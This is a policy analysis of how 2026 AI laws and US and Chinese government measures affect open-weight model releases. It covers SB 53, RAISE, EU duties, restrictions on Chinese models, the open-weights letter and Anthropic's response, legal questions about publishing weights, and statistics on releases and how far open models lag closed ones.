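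The university has no obligations under the American laws because they define a frontier developer by how much computing the developer itself has used. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that companies which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers under RAISE. In Europe, the university would become the provider of the modified model only if it used about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, nearly 7,000 times as many as it did.

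SB 1047 would have required the company to decide, before release, whether strangers could turn the model into a weapon, and to defend that decision in court if necessary. SB 53 requires it only to fill in a form. If its revenue rose above $500 million, it would also need a safety framework, and California could fine it for not following the framework. But neither American law would stop it from releasing the model.

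The EU rules do not depend on revenue, so the company would still have most of its EU duties if it were based in San Francisco. If it had used 9 × 10^25 operations instead, it would have no duties under SB 53 or RAISE, but its EU duties would stay the same.

### Did open-source groups change their position?

The open-source groups that opposed SB 1047 do not seem to have opposed SB 53. The opponents named in the Assembly's analysis are business associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) had asked Newsom to "pursue alternatives that address concrete AI risks", and SB 53 comes much closer to that than SB 1047 did because it has no duties concerning derivative models and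 no ban on release.

The groups' silence does not show that they supported the bill, though, and the bill changed far more than their stated principles did. Stuart Russell was among the academics who praised SB 53 in Wiener's press release, but he had also backed SB 1047, so his support does not show that any critics had changed their minds. Li welcomed the principles behind SB 53, which is better evidence that a narrower law could win over an opponent.

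In June 2026, Mozilla, Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked California legislators to amend SB 1000, a bill revising the state's AI Transparency Act, because it would require developers to revoke licences in some circumstances. Open-source licences are meant to be permanent, so that people can safely build on what they download. The transparency act is not aimed at catastrophes, but the complaint resembles the one about SB 1047's shutdown duty, since both concern a developer's power to take back models it has released.

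Some in the free-software movement disagreed. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000* (2026), a model letter for Californians to send to their senators, accuses the companies of deliberately misunderstanding open-source licensing to resist a law they dislike.

### New rules and enforcement in 2026

Some legislators have exempted openly licensed software from new laws. California changed its age-checking law to do this, and Slater reports that Colorado took a similar approach in its own. Both laws concern children's safety, not catastrophic risk.

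A European rule could restrict some open developers more than SB 53 does. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mayer Brown explains that the ban includes systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent this. Wernick and Meding point out that the AI Act's exemptions for research and open source do not cover prohibited practices. Users can often remove an open image generator's safeguards, so it is unclear whether those safeguards would count as reasonable measures. A developer who publishes only the weights might argue that the ban does not apply because a model is not a complete system.

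There is no publicly known enforcement action against an open-weight developer under SB 53 or the EU's general-purpose rules, and RAISE is not yet in force. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. But CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only if those fail. Officials could therefore press a company to change or delay an open release without the public knowing. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports on safety incidents starting in 2027, but it will combine cases and remove names, so readers may not be able to tell which ones involved open models.

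## Who tried to restrict open models in 2026, and for what reasons?

Most attempts came from American officials and members of Congress, who were worried about Chinese models rather than open release in general. In July, some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of the best Chinese open models, but they had not imposed one by early December. The Department of Homeland Security had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but no federal rule stopped private companies, universities or individuals from downloading Chinese weights. Officials spoke mostly about rivalry with China and hacking. Anthropic raised the danger of catastrophe, but it asked for mandatory safety tests rather than a ban.

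### An order against two closed models

The most drastic order of the year applied to closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the White House had flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic had disputed its severity. The models stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

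Both sides of the later argument about open models could cite this episode. Anthropic could obey only because both models were closed, but an order to a single company also took a product away from customers around the world. The programmer Simon Willison thought open-model companies could reasonably fear a ban on "safety" grounds after what had happened to Fable 5 (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*).

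### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Four days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration was showing signs it could ban cutting-edge Chinese models. Officials had considered four measures the year before:

- The Commerce Department could have put several Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled technology unless they have a licence.
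- The National Security Agency and a White House cybersecurity office could have published a warning about Chinese AI companies, to discourage Americans from using their models.
- The president could have ordered American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models, and it circulated draft rules inside the government.

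Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four. Some of those colleagues had since left the White House, and K3 was cheap and nearly as good as American models, which gave supporters of restrictions another chance. One source expected purchasing rules, threats of listing, and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models, an approach "slower and more durable" than an outright ban.

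The evidence for an imminent ban was thin. It came from anonymous sources, and officials' public statements were narrower than a ban. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open models but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by training on its output, a practice called distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese companies whose distillation amounted to theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing open models from theft would let the administration act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

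Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, called the accusation technically weak and quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought the timing made it unlikely that Fable 5 had any effect on K3. The dates partly support him, since Anthropic had taken Fable 5 offline for much of the five weeks before K3 appeared.

### The letter defending open weights

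Twenty-five companies and groups published Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. It urged the government not to prohibit open weights. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Early signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and several opponents of SB 1047, among them Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and Mozilla.

The signatories argued that open models let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training it themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. Customers could also keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders could find flaws in an open model that they would never see in a closed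 one.

The signatories asked for more computing power for researchers and start-ups, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They also wanted the government to address unlawful copying with targeted rules and leave ordinary distillation alone. They did not mention China, as Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* pointed out, although the dispute was about Chinese models.

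Constantin (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that the three leading American developers of closed models did not sign on the first day. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 2 August, Willison counted 235 signatories, and Anthropic was not among them.

OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because two days before the letter came out, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allied against researchers and start-ups who wanted broad access. But the letter did not commit anyone to publishing a model, and a company could support it while earning nearly all its money from closed ones.

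### What Anthropic asked for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company post on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people. He wrote that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were published. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese company trained in secret and gave only to the army and the security ministry. He also worried that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and thought open-weight models might be riskier than closed ones in this respect. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help,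 because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses."

He also proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop industrial-scale distillation. He proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared they would help attackers more, because a country would need years to produce and distribute a defence against an engineered virus. The signatories took their examples of defence from cybersecurity, where a company can sometimes fix a flaw within days, so the two sides were partly talking about different dangers.

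David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, did not accept that Anthropic's motives were so pure. On 19 July, he had written that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An anonymous source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, so this neither confirms nor refutes Amodei's denial. Amodei's public opposition to a ban on business use counts somewhat in his favour, because the ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors.

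### Would mandatory tests amount to a ban?

Sacks and other critics said that safety scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which large companies benefit from rules that make it harder for their rivals to release models. Sacks also accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues.

The critics have a point. If open and closed models had to meet the same pass mark, a closed model might pass with its filters in place while an equally capable open model failed because users can remove its safeguards. If every open model near the frontier failed for this reason, the tests would amount to an unstated ban on the most capable open models.

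Amodei answered that nobody should decide in advance whether open models are more dangerous or whether developers can reduce the danger. He said this "is something that should emerge from testing". He mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer. He also supported exempting less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. Fortune (2026) added, in reply to Sacks, that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

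Stopping the release of an open model that fails such a test is reasonable if the test measures danger well and the pass mark is sensible. But Amodei's post did not set a pass mark or say who would choose it. Axios reports that Anthropic had separately proposed a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which would screen advanced models before release. Aviation officials can refuse to certify an aircraft, so a regulator of this kind could presumably block a release. A law that only required developers to run the tests and publish the results would not ban anything.

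The exemption also depends on a model's capabilities, regardless of who made it. Moonshot was a start-up when it built K3. A university that trained a very capable model would need to test it, and if the capability threshold never rose, more academic models would reach it each year.

Another difficulty, which Amodei accepted, is that testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government taking part. He thought this was possible for biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to fear them. Until China took part, American developers might have to withhold models while users downloaded similar ones from China.

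Others also proposed compulsory checks. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, called for mandatory testing of cutting-edge models. ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would vet models with the industry's help, similar to a plan from Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis.

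### What the two governments did

In August, the White House settled on a much milder framework, under which companies could voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. It did not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly did not restrict open models once developers had released them. Some experts complained that this gave Chinese companies an advantage, since many of the best open models were Chinese.

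The Department of Homeland Security had already acted against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in an order dated 24 July, the same day as the open letter. The public learned of the order only in October. It required civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). Agencies could request exceptions, and the order did not apply to national security systems.

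The order did not apply to private users, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It could still affect some researchers. If a university laboratory built a program on a DeepSeek model and offered it to a civilian agency, the agency would probably have to refuse it. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far.

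On 1 October, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would bar the federal government from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software built on those models. The bill would allow limited exceptions, including one for security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba.

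The defence bill also covered derivative models, meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. SB 1047 had used a similar idea to hold the original developer responsible for what others made of its model, but the defence bill would place the burden on those who modified it. An American professor who fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen could publish the result, but the Pentagon could not use it, however small or harmless the model was. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) expected such rules to make federal suppliers more cautious about Chinese models in general.

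On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They recommended keeping these models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telecommunications equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment.

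The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that builds its products around a Chinese model may take months to replace it, and the model might contain hidden flaws that ordinary tests miss. But the company can keep using weights it already holds even if the Chinese developer changes its terms, so it depends on the developer mostly for future models. The chairmen noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

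On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covered the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempted technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

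The Chinese draft would therefore not affect models already in circulation. It could affect new ones, because officials could still delay or refuse a release under the simpler licensing. For foreign universities that rely on Qwen, this could matter more than any of the American proposals. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until it issues a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

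| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce directive, 12 June | Foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both closed | Adopted. The models were offline for nearly three weeks. |
| Homeland Security order, 24 July | Civilian agencies' use of DeepSeek and products built with it | Adopted |
| White House framework, August | Nothing. Companies may submit closed models for review. | Adopted, voluntary |
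| Commerce rule, 16 November | Chinese AI companies' remote access to advanced American chips | Adopted |
| Entity List designations for distillation | Exports to the Chinese developers | Threatened in July, not carried out by mid-October |
| Mandatory tests before release | Capable models, open or closed | Proposed by Anthropic, Warner and others |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern" | Bill |
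| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Defense Department use of Chinese models and their derivatives | Proposed |
| House chairmen's recommendations | Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Proposed |
| China's export controls | Exports of 23 AI technologies, with an exemption for what is already public | Draft, with advance registration required |

The Commerce Department added companies to the Entity List on 24 November, including a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) explains that the department suspected them of diverting AI chips to China, which is unrelated to publishing model weights.

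### Why did they want restrictions?

Rivalry with China explains most of the American measures. The Homeland Security order, both proposals in Congress and the chairmen's recommendations apply to models based on their country of origin. The defence bill would cover a small Chinese model that summarises restaurant reviews, but not a French or American open model that was far better at hacking. The concern predates K3. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026) reports that in April Kratsios promised to crack down on foreign companies that extracted capabilities from American models.

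The chairmen complained that the United States lacked a competitive open model at the price customers wanted. They did not object to openness itself, and their first set of recommendations was headed "Build the American Alternative". If American companies published better models, this part of the case for restrictions would weaken.

Every side had commercial interests, and each kept pointing out the others'. Developers of closed models would gain customers if Chinese models disappeared. Nvidia, which led the defence of open weights, sells the chips that run them. It had also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open model in October. DoorDash signed the letter and was one of the three companies the House committees were investigating. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, though they don't make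 any argument wrong.

The fear of hacking had better evidence behind it, including American and British government tests of K3. The chairmen cited an American developer's report that the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. They said removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. They also described a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

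These concerns apply to capable open models from any country, so they do not support a rule that covers only Chinese ones. They give even less support to a rule that covers only what American companies run on their own computers, because an attacker outside the United States could still use DeepSeek against a bank in Seoul.

Concern about catastrophe had the least influence on what governments adopted. The clearest example is Amodei's argument about engineered viruses, which led him to ask for tests and reject a ban. Anthropic also joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a petition for tools to "deliberately pace" the development of frontier AI. The petition and MIRI's proposed treaty were both about how fast companies build powerful models, whether or not they publish the weights.

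The open-source companies were right in July that restrictions were possible, but the people pressing hardest for them were not those worried about human extinction. The motives overlap a little. An official who wants to hurt a Chinese competitor may talk about safety because it sounds better, and officials can use a power created for one purpose to pursue another. Sacks is suspicious of safety rules largely because of that possibility.

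### Are weights protected speech?

The First Amendment's protection of speech limits what the US government can stop people from publishing. The leading cases about software grew out of universities. Daniel Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he began fighting to publish an encryption program, which the government treated as a munition that needed an export licence. In 1999, three judges of the federal appeals court in California ruled that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed with a law professor that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

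Neither case settles the question for weights. Nobody can read a model's billions of numbers the way programmers read and learn from source code, so a government lawyer would say that weights are closer to a machine than to an essay. A developer's lawyer could reply that scientists publish weights to report their results, and that others study them to learn how models work.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online, because the law targeted the program's function. A narrow rule against publishing models shown to help make biological weapons might survive for the same reason. A general ban on publishing weights would be much harder to defend, because it would suppress many harmless models.

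A ban on using Chinese models may violate the constitutional rights of American users, even though Moonshot, as a company in Beijing, has few such rights itself. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office for foreign communist propaganda before they could receive it. But in January 2025, the Court let Congress force the sale or closure of TikTok's American service, mainly because China might collect its users' data. That reasoning applies better to a chatbot run from China than to weights on a university's own server, which don't need to send any data back to the developer.

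The Homeland Security order and the defence bill would be easier to defend in court than a ban on private use, because the government has far more freedom to decide what it buys and runs itself.

### How does export law treat published models?

American export rules exclude most published technology and software. The Commerce Department counts something as published if it is available to the public, including online, without restrictions on its further distribution. A developer who posts weights on a public website therefore does not normally need an export licence, even though people in every country can download them. In January 2025 the department announced controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but followed this principle and left out open ones. It abandoned those controls a few months later.

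A second exclusion protects universities by covering fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share, provided they have not accepted secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export, but foreign students can usually work on a model that their laboratory intends to publish. They may not be able to work on secret weights borrowed from a company, which is a drawback of lending weights as a substitute for open release.

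The Commerce Department wrote these exclusions and can narrow them. It keeps some control over certain published encryption software, and in 2020 it decided that posting files for making guns with automated machine tools could require a licence. It could try a similar rule for model weights above some level of danger, though a developer would probably challenge it as a restraint on speech.

The June directive suggests a faster way to restrict open models. The department might send a similar letter to an American company that had finished a powerful model but not yet uploaded it, and argue that the weights were still unpublished. Nobody has tested that argument in court, and lawyers were already disputing whether using a closed model on someone else's computer counts as an export.

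Export controls are an odd tool for keeping Chinese models out. Officials had floated what Just Security called the "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports". The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, but someone who downloads weights is receiving them. Axios wrote that a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence, which seems too strong for open weights. The House Homeland Security Committee noted that Zhipu was already on the list but its latest weights were publicly available. A listing could still deter companies that want a commercial relationship with the developer, such as paid support.

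The supply-chain powers that Commerce officials considered in 2025 would suit the purpose better. The department used them in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, though it did not punish people who kept using their existing copies. But those powers rest on an emergency law that exempts "informational materials", and judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block President Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. Congress could avoid this problem with a new law.

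### What could officials enforce?

Tom's Hardware pointed out that an outright ban on downloadable models could be nearly impossible to enforce. The House chairmen themselves described how someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without telling anyone where it came from.

Officials could inspect cloud companies, require federal contractors to declare which models they use, and make universities do the same as a condition of research grants, but they would have little chance of finding a copy on a criminal's computer. The burden would therefore fall mainly on people who obey the law, including researchers who study Chinese models to find their flaws.

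Restrictions on the hardware needed to train future models are easier to enforce, because chips are physical objects and data centres are hard to hide. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if officials apply them at the right points. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) welcomed the rule. If it works, Moonshot may find it harder to train a successor to K3. American companies and universities would then have fewer new Chinese models to choose from, even without a ban on downloading them.

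## Has open release declined since 2024, and would the figures reveal a chilling effect?

Open release has not declined since 2024. Developers publish at least as many major open-weight models as they did then, and the best of them are still only a few months behind the best closed ones. But Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open models, while American companies published very few between the summer of 2024 and October 2026. The figures can't rule out a chilling effect in the United States, because American companies publish so few major models that no one would notice if lawyers persuaded them to withhold one a year.

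### Releases and downloads

Any count of major releases depends on who decides which ones are major. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) put 18 key open-weight models on a timeline that begins in February 2023. Nathan Lambert has helped build open models and writes a newsletter about them.

| Year | Models on Lambert's timeline | American | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
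| 2023 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2026, to August | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Several more large models have appeared since August. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October, and the French company Mistral released Large 4, which has a trillion weights, later that month. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November and Amazon published Ergo's on 1 December, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). These four would bring the timeline's total for 2026 to eight models, five of them Chinese and two American.

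Lambert chose the models by hand, and another expert would choose differently. The website *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks 324 open models, of which only 23 beat every earlier open model. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described 2025 as a "Cambrian Explosion" of open models and counted only four substantial providers of closed ones. None of these sources suggests that open release is dying out.

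Downloads have also moved towards China. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads up to August 2025 and found that the dominance of Google, Meta and OpenAI had declined sharply in favour of Chinese companies and independent developers. Scientists' use of open models shifted in the same direction.

A lack of demand doesn't explain why American companies published so few open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and quality, even though the Chinese models usually come out first.

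Download counts are a rough measure of how much a model is used. An automated program may download the same model hundreds of times, while a company that downloads it once may serve it to millions of people.

### How far behind are open models?

Sebastian Raschka, who writes books about language models, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time.

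| Open model | Country | Weights published | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | United States | December 2026 | 175 |

By this measure, the best open model of late 2026 was slightly closer to the closed frontier than Llama 3.1 405B was in the summer of the SB 1047 debate, but the best American open model was much further behind. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, compared with 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka put the Chinese and American leaders about three months apart.

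The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later. This is one reason averages over a longer period tend to be higher. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026. It had estimated three months in October 2025.

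Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling for closed models, so the best of them can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. If both trends held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch AI's averages rose between 2025 and 2026, however, so they don't show the lag shrinking.

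All these figures may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or not. The gap also varies by subject. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model at hacking, GLM-5.3, matched the scores closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

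The measures differ even more about the past. According to the LessWrong post, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The website that tracks 324 models shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3, which was released only a month earlier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored DeepSeek V3 almost level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5. Depending on the measure they chose, people could probably argue either that a law had widened the gap or that it had done no harm.

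The gap also depends on how fast closed models improve, which has nothing to do with whether open developers fear lawsuits. A change of a month or two is poor evidence for or against a chilling effect. SemiAnalysis's scores show a clearer trend over a longer period. It gave Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, 39.9, about half the 75.7 it gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, but by its reckoning open models had closed most of the gap by the end of 2024.

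### What growth in open release can prove

Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the models published since then can't disprove predictions about its effects. Open models have flourished without the bill, but it might have led to the gradual phasing out that the R Street Institute's coalition predicted.

Growth does count against the broader fear that talk of catastrophe and the bills it inspired would end open release. Developers have kept publishing open models since the summer of 2024, even as California and New York passed safety laws, the EU began to apply its own, and American officials discussed a ban on Chinese models. Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that in the previous six weeks a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, while Washington had "debated a ban and declined it".

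However, most of the growth came from Chinese companies, which had little reason to fear a Californian court. Open release shifted from the United States to China, as it would have if American developers had been afraid of the law and Chinese developers had not.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. Lambert's timeline has no American model between Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and gpt-oss in August 2025. SB 1047 was vetoed early in that period, SB 53 had not passed, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply. Companies might have been worried about future laws, but they had more reason to worry in the summer of 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model yet.

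Meta also published Llama 4 in April 2025. Many developers found it disappointing, and Lambert left it off the timeline. The American gap was therefore partly one of quality, which a law is unlikely to have caused.

### American releases before and after the new laws

A better test is to compare American releases before and after particular laws took effect. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Three days later, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. No American model appears on Lambert's timeline for the following eight months, but Meta and Amazon published large models in the last quarter of the year.

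American companies published no models of this standing from January to August 2026, but that could easily have been luck and does not show that SB 53 frightened developers. If they normally publish two such models a year, as they did in 2023 and 2024, and the releases come at random, the chance of seeing none in a given eight months is about 26 percent.

A real effect can also be hard to detect when few models are released. If a law cut the normal rate from two models a year to one, there would still be two or more releases in about one year in four. Researchers would need many years of data to notice the difference, and by then the models, companies and laws would all have changed.

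Many of the published models were probably too small to fall under the strictest duties. Gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the model's size but not the number of operations used to train it. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, so training it takes much less computation than its total size suggests.

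At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Meta would have had to train Muse Spark Open on about 400 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in both SB 53 and SB 1047. By the same estimate, the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B correspond to only about 16 trillion tokens. Companies now use more computation in later stages of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, so the total for Muse Spark Open could be much higher than the amount needed to process its training text. Still, it may well have fallen below the threshold. If so, its release is not evidence of how developers respond to either bill.

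The model is more likely to have crossed the EU's threshold. Doing so would take about 40 trillion tokens. Meta still published the model, more than two months after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers.

### Why did Meta close its best models?

Meta's change of strategy is the most important case, because Meta was the American company that critics of SB 1047 most expected to stop publishing. On 8 April 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark* announced Meta's first new model in a year, and Meta did not release the weights. *Life After Llama* described this as a pivot away from the open strategy that had made Llama popular.

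Meta soon resumed open release. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Hugging Face, 2026). When it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it launched a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and a few days later published Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training.

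Meta now publishes older or smaller models and sells access to its best ones. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had already written in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

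Neither man blamed a law. Companies do not always give their real reasons, and citing safety makes them look better than citing profit. But Meta readily criticises regulation. It refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, and it publicly blamed European rules when it withheld some Llama models. If fear of liability had led it to keep Muse Spark closed, it would have had good reason to tell legislators.

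Closing the weights would also have been a poor way to escape the new laws. SB 53 and the EU's duties for models with systemic risk both apply to large closed models as well as open ones. Meta accepted European obligations for the closed Muse Spark from the start. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which the EU requires, gives the model's European launch date as "4/8/26". In the American date format that is 8 April, the day Meta announced the model.

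Competition explains more. In 2024, Zuckerberg argued that publishing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because Meta, unlike closed developers, did not make its money by selling access to models. Meta now offers its models to other developers through its own service. Lambert ranks Meta's Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional tests, and roughly level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Meta would lose much more revenue by giving away a model that customers would pay for than by giving away one that trails its competitors.

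The licence for Muse Spark Open supports the same conclusion. Companies that deploy the model and earn more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate agreement with Meta. Lambert says other open developers use similar terms to get a share of the revenue when someone resells access to their models.

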